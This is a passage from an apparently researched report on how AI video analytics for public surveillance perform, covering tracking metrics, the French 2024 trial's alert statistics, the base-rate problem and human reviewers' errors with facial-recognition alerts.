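IDTP is the number of detections with the right identity under this pairing. IDFP is the number of the software's remaining detections, and IDFN is the number of real appearances that the software missed or assigned to another identity.

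HOTA, short for higher order tracking accuracy, scores detection and linking separately and then combines them:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct, false and missed ones. AssA measures linking. As *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) explains, each correct detection gets its own score:

A = TPA ÷ (TPA + FNA + FPA)

TPA counts the detections in which this person has this identity. FNA counts her other appearances, which the software missed or assigned to another identity, and FPA counts the identity's detections that are not of her. AssA averages A over all correct detections. The final HOTA score is an average over 19 levels of strictness about how closely the boxes must fit.

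Neither IDF1 nor HOTA distinguishes between splitting one person's route in two and joining two people under one identity, although these errors matter very differently to a reviewer. If a person is in view for 100 frames and the software detects her perfectly but gives her a new identity halfway through, IDF1 is 50 per cent and HOTA is 71 per cent. The scores are the same if two people are in view for 100 frames each, one after the other, and the software detects both perfectly but gives them the same identity.

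### Results from 2025 and 2026

The AI City Challenge is a yearly computer-vision competition that includes a multi-camera tracking contest. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest's data, which comes mostly from simulated warehouses, hospitals and shops. In 2026, systems had to follow people, forklifts, robots and other machines, seven types in all, through five warehouse scenes with 4 to 20 cameras each. Two of the scenes were real warehouses, with 4 and 7 cameras.

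In the table, "live" means that a method uses no future frames, though the method may still be too slow to keep up with the cameras.

| Test | Method | HOTA | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: 4–20 cameras per warehouse, simulated and real | ELMO, entry of 6 November | 65.8 | not stated |
| | Naeem and colleagues, after the deadline | 62.4 | no |
| | EVA, official winner | 56.5 | yes |
| | Tran and colleagues | 52.0 | yes, except for filling short gaps afterwards |
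| | Shrestha and colleagues | 38.0 | yes |
| 2025: 504 cameras in 23 simulated scenes, including training data | ZV, also used depth data | 69.9 | no |
| | Metropolis-Sparse4D | 67.3 | yes |

The 2026 scores are lower because the test was harder, with real scenes and no depth data. In 2024, systems had to follow only people and locate them only on the floor. The best method that year, which used future frames, scored 81.2, and the best live method scored 67.7.

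On one graphics processor, Shrestha and colleagues' system handled 16 cameras at about 31 frames a second, just above the cameras' 30. This speed excludes the time to decode the images and move them to the processor. At the settings Naeem and colleagues chose for people, the detector alone took nearly eight minutes on an H100 to process one minute of video from 16 cameras.

Naeem and colleagues also examined the official winner's detector, which gave the typical person eight successive identities in validation scenes about five minutes long. Half the gaps between identities lasted more than eight seconds, the longest gap that Naeem and colleagues' live linking step can bridge. Linking whole tracks after the recording ended reduced the eight identities to three. An investigator can use this linking the next day, but an operator following the bag's owner live cannot.

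The benchmark figures for real cameras with gaps between them are older. *Applications of a Graph Theoretic Based Clustering Framework in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an IDF1 of 50.9 on the harder test of DukeMTMC, which has footage from eight outdoor cameras. For vehicles, *Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking of Vehicles using Metadata-Aided Re-ID* (2021) lists earlier methods with an IDF1 between about 40 and 60. Current systems may well do better, but the 2026 warehouse scores don't measure by how much.

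### Why the scores may not carry over

The 2026 score averages over object types, so it may not show how well a system follows people. Naeem and colleagues, for example, scored 40.1 for people and 60.9 for pallet trucks on their validation scenes. The contest also gives more weight to scenes with more objects. The two real warehouses are among the three test scenes with the fewest objects, so they probably count for less than the simulated ones.

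Simulation also provides information that a system in a real station would have to work out, such as the number of people present. Tran and colleagues gave their software the exact number in the synthetic scenes, and it kept that many tracks. They had to turn off this fixed track count in the real warehouses.

Two validation scenes show how appearance affects tracking. They have the same people, movements and cameras, but software has redrawn one with different surfaces and textures. Naeem and colleagues scored 46.2 for people in the original scene and 31.6 in the redrawn one. Worse detection may explain some of that drop, but 459 of the 606 similar-looking pairs that their simultaneity rule rejected were in the redrawn scene, so the software did rate many different people there as similar. Warehouse workers in similar clothes cause the same problem.

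Occlusion, where something blocks a camera's view, limits how much extra cameras can help. In the original scene, 54 per cent of the person appearances that the detector missed were visible to only one camera, so the other cameras could not help. Nearly half of the missed appearances were less than 40 pixels tall on every camera, which leaves little detail for an appearance vector.

Results also depend on whether the system was trained on video from the site. The public detector that Naeem and colleagues used scored 69 for people in a scene from its training data, but only 39 to 45 in validation scenes. Munsif and colleagues distinguish tests with new people from tests with new camera angles, and a system can pass one and fail the other. In another contest of the 2026 challenge, models trained on traffic video from an American city had to detect objects in a European one. Milestone Systems'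 *What happens when traffic AI model meets a new city?* (2026) concludes that a model that works well in one city may be 50 per cent less accurate in another. That figure is for detection, but it also matters for following vehicles, because the software must detect a vehicle before it can link it between cameras.

Wang and colleagues say that a high score does not show that a system is ready for deployment, and they do not authorise use of the data for surveillance of real people.

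### A route that belongs to two people

When a route breaks off, the reviewer can see the break and look for the person by eye. A wrong link is harder to notice because the screen still shows an unbroken line from the hall to the platform, with a clip from each camera. If the software switched to the wrong person between the third and fourth cameras, the first three clips show the bag's owner and the last three show a stranger in a similar coat.

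Once the software has mistaken a stranger for the owner, it may follow the stranger correctly through every later handover. A reviewer who compares the last three clips will see the same woman in each, which seems to confirm the route. A quick look at the images before and after the gap between cameras may not reveal the error either, because the software matched her because she resembled the owner. The reviewer has to closely compare the last clear image before each gap with the first one after it, preferably alongside the other possible matches.

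Joining more tracks gives the reviewer longer routes, but also more of these mistakes. When Naeem and colleagues linked whole tracks after the recording, the share of a person's appearances under the same identity rose from 25 to 44 per cent on average, but the share of an identity's detections that belonged to the same person fell from 72 to 64 per cent. If staff on the platform act on a mistaken route, they may stop a woman who was never near the bag because the screen appears to show her leaving it.

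## How events become alerts, and how many are wrong

A person who stands on a railway track for a minute satisfies the intrusion rule in hundreds of frames. Control-room staff do not want hundreds of alerts about it, so deployers set filters that hold back repeats, very short events and probable mistakes. Each filter can also hold back a real event, and the reviewer cannot tell when this happens.

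### What each filter can hold back

A higher threshold removes weak detections, both false ones and correct ones of people or objects that are hard to see. Shadows on a platform may stop triggering alerts, but so may a person in dark clothes at the far end.

A minimum duration filters out brief events. For abandoned bags, the Comité d'évaluation gives the example of a suitcase with nobody beside it for one minute. The software in the French trial could not identify people, so it could not tell the owner from a stranger who stopped next to the bag. A bag can stand in a busy hall all day without an alert if somebody comes close every 50 seconds and restarts the clock.

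To limit repeated alerts at RATP, the provider set a minimum gap between two alerts from the same camera, zone and type of event. If the gap were ten minutes and a track worker triggered an alert at 14:00, a trespasser crossing that zone at 14:04 would trigger nothing. RATP shortened the gap to 30 seconds because its stations are so busy that a longer one might have hidden something serious. With the shorter gap, however, a puddle that the software mistakes for a bag can produce up to 120 alerts an hour.

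Deployers can also switch the analysis off when nobody is available to read the alerts. SNCF's reviewers worked from 6:30 a.m. to 2 a.m., leaving four and a half hours uncovered. The Comité d’évaluation mentions night hours as a sensible time to stop the analysis, but it also reports that transport operators see the great majority of intrusions at night.

If three cameras film the same trespasser, the reviewer may get three alerts. RATP's waiting time would not have prevented this, because it applied to each camera separately. Software can merge alerts that come from nearby places at nearly the same time, but two people who climb down from opposite platforms can then appear as one incident. A reviewer who sees one of them leave may close the case while the other is still on the track. Software that merges alerts by appearance has the same problem whenever re-identification wrongly matches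 two people.

Priority only changes the order in which alerts appear, so no alerts are lost if the reviewer reaches the end of the queue. At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, one municipal police officer at a time handled the alerts from 17 cameras. The software produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or one every 30 seconds on average. The officers handled 25,639 of them and never got to the other 11,555. If alerts are ranked by priority in a queue like that, the low-priority ones go unreviewed.

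A second model, such as one of the vision-language models described earlier, can check the first model's alerts and reject many false ones. It will also reject some correct alerts, for instance when it misses a small figure on the track.

The losses at each filter add up. If real events must pass five filters that each let through 95 per cent of them, and the filters err independently, only about 77 per cent get through all five. The list of alerts doesn't show how many real events were missed, because it includes only those that got through.

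### Why a tiny error rate still gives mostly false alerts

Suppose software judges each of 300 streams every 10 seconds. That makes 8,640 judgements a day for each stream and 2,592,000 for all of them. Suppose also that the false-positive rate is 0.01 per cent, or one wrong alert in 10,000 judgements, and that five real events happen a day, of which the system catches 90 per cent. It then gives about 259 false alerts a day and, on average, 4.5 correct ones:

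precision = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 259.2) = 1.7 per cent

The reviewer gets an alert about every five and a half minutes, and one in every 59 is real. Most of the alerts are wrong because real events are so rare among the millions of moments the detector judges, not because the detector is bad. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The table shows how precision changes when one part of the example changes.

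| Change | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 259 | 4.5 | 1.7% |
| False-positive rate of 0.001% | 26 | 4.5 | 14.8% |
| 50 real events a day | 259 | 45 | 14.8% |
| Only 30 cameras, which film all five events | 26 | 4.5 | 14.8% |
| A second model rejects 95% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones | 13 | 4.1 | 23.8% |

Choosing the right 30 cameras helps as much as making the detector ten times better, though it requires knowing where the events will happen. Even the second model produces three wrong alerts for every correct one.

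For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1.7 in a million, or one false alert per camera every 67 days. A few hours of test footage cannot show that a system achieves this rate. Showing that would take months of video from one camera, or several days from a few hundred.

In practice, false alerts come in runs rather than evenly spaced as in the example, so a waiting time between alerts removes most of the repeats. A deployer that counts alerts after this filter will report fewer false alerts than one that counts them before it, even if both use the same software.

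A high base rate can also make a system look good. If the software is set to detect something that happens constantly, most of its alerts will be correct, even if hardly any of them matter.

### Oakland's number-plate alerts

The Oakland, California, police department's 2025 report on its number-plate readers, printed in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026), lists 290 cameras, 638,747,333 plate reads and 1,099,837 watchlist alerts. Although only one read in 581 led to an alert, there were about 3,000 alerts a day, or one every 29 seconds. *Oakland CA PD*, an undated public page by the camera supplier, Flock Safety, lists 293 cameras and 92,964 alerts in 30 days, which is nearly the same daily rate.

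Many of these alerts probably concern the same cars. The police point out that a plate counts as a new read every time it passes a camera. Alerts follow from reads, so a listed car should trigger one at camera after camera, though the police do not say this. Flock Safety counts 1,450,058 vehicles in 30 days, and the police figures come to about 52 million reads in an average 30-day period. If the company counts each vehicle once, the cameras read the average vehicle roughly 36 times in that period. A car on a watchlist that drives as much as the others would then cause about 36 alerts.

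Stolen plates accounted for 620,331 of the 2025 alerts, other agencies' watchlists for 330,905, Oakland's own lists for 111,587, and stolen vehicles for 33,235. The remaining 3,779 were for vehicles linked to a felony. This last figure comes from subtraction because the department's list by type mixes up 2024 and 2025.

The department has dealt with the volume by switching off notifications for stolen plates and stolen vehicles, which together make up 59 per cent of all alerts. It says it does not have the staff to respond to them. It would like to receive them only in quieter hours, but its report says Flock does not yet offer this. So the cameras may correctly recognise a stolen car many times without an officer being notified, unless the car is also on another list.

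The department does not report how many plates were misread, so the number of wrong alerts among the million is unknown. Even a correctly read plate can trigger a wrong alert if the watchlist is out of date. Under the department's policy, the system downloads the general watchlists at least once a day, but the agencies that keep them may update them more often. A stolen car could therefore still trigger alerts for some hours after its owner gets it back.

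The department logged 425 successes with the system in 2025, including 162 arrests. Some came from searches of stored reads rather than alerts, so dividing successes by alerts would not give the precision. The City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports* asks council members to accept the report and decide whether the city should keep using the readers. It gives them the number of alerts but not the share that were correct.

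### How the French trial worked

The French trial produced much better evidence on errors. Under a law of May 2023, the software could analyse live video at and around sports, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree listed eight things it was allowed to report:

- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
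- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- a crowd that is too dense
- the start of a fire

The state chose the software for everyone. A national testing laboratory, the LNE, tried five products on test videos made by the interior ministry. Wintics came first for the Paris region and for public transport, and Videtics came first for the region that includes Cannes. The state also selected a third company, ChapsVision, for other regions, but nobody there took part. Almost all the results are therefore about the Wintics product, which RATP, SNCF and the Paris police headquarters used.

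The ministry ruled out software that keeps learning from the video it analyses. Any improvement during the trial therefore had to come mainly from better settings, better camera positions and more practised staff, although the providers also installed a few updates.

Between 19 April and the end of December 2024, the four deployers used the software on 33 occasions in about 70 places. The usual figure of about 800 cameras is the sum of each deployer's maximum for a single test: about 190 for the Paris police, up to 300 each for RATP and SNCF, and 17 for Cannes. More cameras than that took part overall, since RATP alone changed its selection every two or three days and used 830 different cameras over the Games. The trial cost nearly €900,000.

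### Results by event

The table gives the main counts from the Comité d'évaluation's report. Each deployer judged its own alerts by its own criteria, so small differences between the rows mean little. The police figures are based on the assumption that the headquarters included false alerts in its total.

| Event | Deployer and period | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
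| | SNCF, 56 days of use | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 102 | 38% |
| | SNCF, 56 days of use | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Wrong way | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 2 | 100% |
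| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 4 | 57% |

SNCF's figures are not quite consistent. It says that more than 80 per cent of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. Of these correct alerts, 107 were for objects or density, so at least 685 must have been for intrusions. Yet its intrusion total for 56 days of use, which seems to include the Olympics, is 660. SNCF may have changed its criteria between the two counts. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

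Intrusion and wrong-way detection worked best. SNCF's system detected people who crossed the tracks and others who had entered a closed area to urinate. When committee members watched the wrong-way function, a single step in the wrong direction triggered it. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing and canoeing site, the intrusion function also reacted to branches in the wind, animals and insects.

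Precision for crowd density was high, partly because deployers had set the thresholds so that only extreme crowding triggered an alert. The Cannes festival had no density alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movement so high that there were no alerts during the Olympics, and there had been only one before, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF had two crowd-movement alerts. The Paris police count crowd movement among the functions that performed well, while the Comité d'évaluation lists it first as satisfactory and a little later as uncertain. With so few alerts, only the "uncertain" rating is justified. The software sometimes mistook people who happened to be walking in the same direction for a running crowd.

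Abandoned objects were much harder to identify. Of SNCF's 270 alerts during the Olympics, 168 were wrong. Station furniture caused 94 of these, and reflections, puddles and changes of light caused 35. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment. SNCF considered only 21 of the 270 alerts relevant, about one in 13.

The software also reported bags whose owners were right beside them. It could miss an owner who was sitting down, wore clothes the colour of the floor, or had their legs hidden behind the luggage. It also failed to report an abandoned bag when a stranger stood next to it. Abandoned bags were easiest to recognise when the floor around them was empty, but stations are usually crowded before a concert.

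The committee considered it a more serious error that the software sometimes mistook people who sat or stood still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. The software can repeat this error with someone who spends the day in a station, so staff may look at the same person again and again.

Only Cannes tested firearm detection, because Wintics did not think its software was good enough. The Comité d'évaluation describes the results but gives no count of correct and false firearm alerts. During the festival, many false alerts came from body movements, such as an outstretched arm or somebody scratching their nose. The software missed some of the guns police officers were carrying, especially those held close to the body. At the Christmas market, with cameras mounted lower and better settings, it found soldiers' rifles and a toy weapon from a fairground stall, but still confused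 weapons with bag straps and pushchairs. The only alert in Cannes that made officers go and look concerned a blunt katana won at the fair.

Fire detection reacted to car lights, emergency beacons, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise or sunset. The Paris police abandoned the fallen-person function before using it in operations because it confused people with any object of similar size. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. Even a perfect body detector would have to distinguish someone who has collapsed from someone who has chosen to lie down. Wintics says the function's limits were known when the state bought the software.

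### Calibration, perspective and rain

RATP, SNCF and the Paris police used the same software, but their results depended heavily on how well each had set it up. SNCF at first took nearly two weeks to prepare for occasions that lasted one to three days. During 23 days of such preparation, 437 of its 662 alerts (66 per cent) were wrong. In operation, the share fell to about 43 per cent for intrusion and object alerts combined.

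Drawing the zones was a large part of the work. In a flat image, the head and chest of a passenger on the platform can appear over the track, so the software may report that the passenger is on it. Moving the edge of the zone further out avoids this error, but the software should still report a person sitting on the platform edge with their legs over the track, because that person is in danger. A related error occurred at SNCF, where the software at first reported passengers for getting on and off trains.

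Staff had calibrated many cameras in fine weather. When heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics, some cameras produced so many errors that staff switched them off for a time. At the Gare du Nord, puddles and extra furniture installed for the Games set off false alerts for abandoned objects. Detection was also difficult at night, despite infrared. Results were generally better in corridors and other enclosed spaces than in the open.

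If someone knocks a camera during maintenance, it no longer films the zone that staff drew for it, so it produces false alerts and misses real events until someone recalibrates it. Mounting the camera higher protects it but makes people smaller in the image. Some Paris police cameras sent their video over 4G, and when the connection was slow, too few images arrived for the detection to work properly.

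Cannes had four days to calibrate the system before the festival, and an interior ministry official had to be present. Later in the year, the town chose its cameras more carefully, worked more closely with Videtics and raised the alert thresholds. The officers then found the system much more bearable. Higher thresholds also remove correct alerts, so this does not show that the system detected more. At the Nice–Cannes marathon, however, the software had the permitted direction reversed, and the provider did not correct it in time for the race. At a music awards ceremony, poor coordination with the organisers led to unsuitable alert zones.

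Reviewers could do little about an alert that kept repeating for no good reason. At SNCF, they could pause the camera or redraw the zone only if a ministry representative was present.

### A correct alert that nobody needs

The Comité d’évaluation distinguishes between technical and operational false positives. A technical false positive is a mistake by the software, such as reporting a puddle as a bag. An operational false positive, such as an alert about an authorised worker on the track, matches the settings but is of no use to the reviewer.

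It is not always clear whether an alert is wrong. If the owner of a suitcase stands just outside the picture, the bag is not abandoned, but the software has correctly detected that nobody is visible next to it. For abandoned objects, SNCF counted a closed bag, an opaque bin liner or a gas bottle as relevant, but not a broom or a bucket, because anyone can see what it contains.

Precision depends heavily on which alerts count. RATP's reviewers received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, and the 1,569 correct ones give a precision of 75 per cent. If only the 14 that they forwarded count, precision is 0.7 per cent, lower than in the invented example with 300 cameras. Both figures are legitimate, but the first measures the software's accuracy and the second measures how often reviewing an alert led to forwarding it.

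The Paris police considered 55 of their 431 Paralympic alerts useful and say these allowed the command room to take some action. But in the whole trial, the Comité d'évaluation found only one police intervention, at Vaires-sur-Marne, for a situation that would have gone undetected without the software, and seven such interventions at SNCF. RATP's reviewers referred 62 cases to the control room. The committee says a few of these led staff to intervene, while RATP itself reports 62 operational interventions.

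Some cameras had little chance of being useful. At the Yves-du-Manoir stadium, one pointed at a side entrance that police officers were guarding in person. The software had a better chance at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it watched a large area on an uninhabited island with no permanent patrols, and the police could send a drone to check an alert. SNCF left out the stations near the Stade de France because they had plenty of staff, and left out other stations because nobody could have arrived in time.

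### What the trial did not count

All these percentages cover only the alerts the software raised, so they don't measure how many events it missed. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for a check for missed events on at least a sample, but deployers rarely did one. It would also have liked staff to stage events such as an abandoned bag.

SNCF compared its alerts with the incidents its command post had recorded and found no missed event of the kinds it had set the software to find. This is weak evidence, because an incident that neither the staff nor the software noticed would not be in the records. SNCF also looked into the overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024. The software could not have detected it from the view of any camera set to measure density there, so SNCF did not count this as a missed event, although no alert came.

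The most telling check came during a visit to Vaires-sur-Marne, where committee members saw that the software had reported two police patrols in the forbidden zone. They asked whether any other patrols had been there, which nobody had checked. The police then checked and found only those two, so the software had caught both. This is a good result, but two patrols on one day are too few to establish the recall of a system used in about 70 places.

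The lack of such checks matters most where deployers had set strict limits. RATP received no alerts for crowd movements, so its reviewers had no false ones to criticize, but the same would have been true if the system had been switched off.

### Three readings of the same results

The people who used the software mostly wanted to keep it. Five of SNCF's six video patrollers were in favour of further trials, and one said false alerts did not bother him because he could always see what had caused them. RATP's staff were enthusiastic in an internal survey. Opinions in the Paris police were more mixed, and one officer told the Comité d’évaluation during the Olympics that the software was perhaps the future but not the present. Cannes was very negative after the festival but satisfied by the end of the year. Deployers disagreed on some points, such as whether the screen should mark what had caused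 an alert.

SNCF's best argument rests on a single case rather than on percentages. A person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord had crawled under a locomotive, and an accident could have killed them and stopped trains to London for hours during the Games. If the alert prevented that, it may justify a great many useless ones. RATP makes a similar argument about abandoned objects, which rose by 263 per cent on its network between 2019 and 2023. It hopes to find owners sooner, but so far it has only two relevant object alerts from the Olympics to support that hope.

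Users also say the Games were a poor test because so many police officers, security staff and volunteers were present. RATP's figures partly support this. Only 21 of its 62 referrals came from the Olympics and Paralympics, which suggests the other 41 came from much shorter occasions such as concerts and matches. Reviewers may also have referred more cases while they were learning the system.

Senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d'information*, a report for the Senate's law committee, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. A few weeks before the legal basis was due to expire on 31 March 2025, they recommended a longer trial with some changes. They also argued that the number of interventions cannot be the only measure of usefulness, because an alert may be useful even if the reviewer only looks at the screen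 and finds nothing wrong. That is reasonable, but it makes usefulness hard to disprove, since almost any alert leads somebody to look.

Critics can instead point out that the trial, which covered 33 occasions and cost nearly €900,000, led to very few interventions that staff would not have made anyway. The deployers supplied the performance data and judged which of their alerts were correct. Their representatives sat on the evaluation committee alongside independent members, and both groups approved the chapter on technical performance. This does not show that the figures are wrong, and the report describes failures openly, but nobody outside the trial rechecked the alerts on a large scale.

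The Comité d'évaluation also heard two civil-liberties groups, La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, and discusses the fear that the trial is a first step towards more intrusive systems. The users' wishes lend some support to that fear. RATP staff would like to detect fights and follow individuals without biometrics, and one wanted help finding unlicensed street sellers. SNCF's video operators suggested an automatic search for people in real time.

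The senators' case for more testing is strongest for intrusions, where most alerts were already correct but it is still unclear how useful they are on an ordinary day with ordinary staffing. For abandoned objects, the software would first have to stop reporting benches, buckets and people as abandoned objects. In both cases, more months of use would produce more alerts to count, but would show what the software misses only if the deployers also pay people to search the footage that produced no alert.

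## What a person can catch when checking an alert

A reviewer usually has seconds to decide whether an alert deserves a response. SNCF's alerts did not mark what had triggered them, so a reviewer checking an abandoned-bag alert had to find the bag among other luggage. The reviewer then had to work out whether the owner was nearby, perhaps check a neighbouring camera, and either close the alert or phone someone.

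During the Cannes film festival, officers handled 25,639 alerts in 13 days. Even with one officer at the desk around the clock, that left an average of 44 seconds for each alert, including any time spent on the radio or on other cameras.

A reviewer can err by passing on a false alert or dismissing a correct one. Experiments suggest that which error is more likely depends partly on what the reviewer is used to seeing.

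### Ninety minutes in front of a screen

Sellers of video analytics often point out that even professional camera operators miss a lot. Barry Norton of Milestone Systems, which makes video management software, writes that 42 such operators found only around half of the target behaviours in a 90-minute test.

The test comes from Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*. They first asked 42 full-time operators to watch a 90-minute video and report four types of behaviour, then gave the same task to 31 novices. The 50 per cent figure covers all 73 people, not just the operators. If the novices had found 40 per cent, for example, the operators would have averaged about 57 per cent.

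Norton also writes that concentration can begin to decline after 20 to 30 minutes, but the 42 operators as a group showed no such decline. When Donald and colleagues divided them by the kind of surveillance they did at work, the generalists got worse over time, as did the novices. The specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. The participants also raised many false alarms.

A real shift may be harder than the test. Grier et al. (2003) note that critical events usually make up 2 to 5 per cent of what people see in laboratory studies of sustained attention, and possibly less in real work. Donald's *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance* also cites several control-room studies in which other tasks frequently took operators' attention off the screens.

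The number of pictures a person watches also affects how much they catch. In a 1973 experiment with video from prison cameras, Tickner and Poulton found that people detected 83 per cent of suspicious events on 4 monitors, 84 per cent on 9 and 64 per cent on 16. An operator in Aulnay has about 115 cameras. Nobody can watch that many at once, so an alert that directs the operator to check one of them is a real help.

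But concentrating on one question makes it easier to miss other things. In *You do not talk about Fight Club if you do not notice Fight Club*, Chabris, Weinberger and colleagues (2011) had people run past a staged fight while following a man and counting how often he touched his head. At night, 65 per cent of the runners missed the fight, and 44 per cent of another group missed it in daylight. A reviewer looking for the owner of a bag could similarly miss a fight at the other end of the hall, though running in the dark is a different task from looking at a screen.

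### When most alerts are false

In the earlier invented example with 300 cameras, one alert in 59 was correct. A reviewer would spend nearly the whole shift dismissing false alerts.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. People tend to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

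If the reviewer dismissed correct alerts at that rate, they would pass on only about 3.2 of the 4.5 real events that the 300-camera system's software catches each day, or 63 per cent of the five that occur. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an alert shows the reviewer which camera to look at and what to look for. A trespasser in the middle of an empty track is also much easier to find than a tool in a full suitcase.

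People also respond less often to alarms they do not trust. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. They could not tell which alarms were genuine, so those who responded to a quarter of them ignored most of the genuine ones.

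Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false warnings. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined real warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more of the genuine ones or responded later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came, because they were following the traffic themselves.

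The students had to leave their main task to respond to an alarm they could not check, whereas the controllers already had the relevant information in front of them. Camera operators could be in either position. If the live picture opens with the alert, the operator can check it at a glance, which may be why false alerts did not bother the SNCF patroller mentioned earlier. An operator who has to log in to another system, or phone a station to ask whether a worker is authorised to be on the track, is more tempted to ignore a doubtful alert.

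As another remedy, Donald's thesis proposes inserting artificial images into the video for operators to find. Airports already do this with luggage X-rays, projecting pictures of weapons into scans of real bags. The inserted images make targets seem less rare to operators. Donald argues that they should depict behaviour connected with real incidents, because unrelated images could distract operators from that behaviour.

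### When most alerts are right

If nearly every alert is correct, the reviewer has to find the rare mistake. This is now usual in police live facial recognition, where an alert shows an officer the passer-by's picture next to the watchlist picture.

Comparing two photographs of a stranger is harder than most people expect. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The system searched a large database for the most similar faces, and people decided whether the applicant was among them. Students made errors in more than half the cases with adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

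The task was so hard partly because the software had chosen the candidates for their resemblance. The same thing happens when a watchlist produces a false alert. The officer has to compare the wanted man with the passer-by the software rated most similar to him, and people often see the resemblance too.

The officer is also used to seeing correct matches. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, showed people pairs of photographs taken about a year and a half apart. People missed a larger share of the mismatches when only 10 per cent of the pairs showed two different people than when half did. Letting people correct their answers, asking how certain they were and offering a second look did not remove the effect.

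Better software can therefore make the reviewer worse at finding the errors that remain. Total errors may still fall a great deal, but the reviewer contributes less to the reduction.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it, also makes wrong alerts harder to catch. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar the two faces in each pair were. Some volunteers saw a label giving an earlier decision on whether the faces matched, and others saw no label. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, whether the volunteers thought the decision came from a computer or a person.

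The volunteers had not stopped looking at the faces. They could tell matching pairs from different ones as well as before, but a label that said "match" made them accept weaker evidence for one. Researchers separate these two things with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose an officer without a label accepts 80 per cent of true matches and 20 per cent of false ones. That gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7. If a "match" label lowers the evidence the officer requires by half a standard deviation, the officer accepts 91 per cent of true matches and 37 per cent of false ones, nearly twice as many false matches as before. The d′ is still about 1.7.

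Ignoring a system that is better at the task than the person makes the results less accurate. Carragher and Hancock (2023), in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, gave people the decisions of a system that was right more than 90 per cent of the time. With this help, people were more accurate than they were alone, but less accurate than the system. They failed to correct many of the system's errors, even on pairs that most people judge correctly without help, and overruled many of its correct decisions.

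Something similar happens in British police work with recorded images, where officers submit a picture of a suspect and the software returns possible matches. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that government inspectors found investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it. In a Home Office survey, about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identification, which it does not. The survey reached only 13 per cent of eligible users of the national database, so the share among all users could be quite different.

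According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the inspectors also found that some officers treated the software's scores as entirely accurate. The group names Alvi Choudhury, who spent nine hours in custody, as one of those wrongly arrested. These cases involve searches of stored pictures, where an investigator has hours or days to look for other evidence, while an officer who receives a live alert has only until the person walks away.

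### Live facial recognition in London

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, observed six of the force's ten test deployments and counted 42 alerts they could analyse. Officers judged 16 of these not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost 4 in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 people they stopped confirmed the match for 8 and disproved it for 14.

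Looking at the pictures helped officers choose whom to stop. Of the 42 alerts, 8 (19 per cent) led to a verified match, but among the people officers stopped, the share was 36 per cent. If all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, officers caught 16 of at least 30 false alerts, or about half. Some of the rejected alerts may have been correct, but nobody checked the identity of the people officers let go.

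The Metropolitan Police at the time gave an error rate of about 0.1 per cent, which it calculated by dividing errors by the number of faces the system had processed. Fussey and Murray instead calculated the share of alerts that were verified as correct matches. The police figure may interest a passer-by, since it is the chance of setting off a false alert, but an officer checking an alert needs Fussey and Murray's figure.

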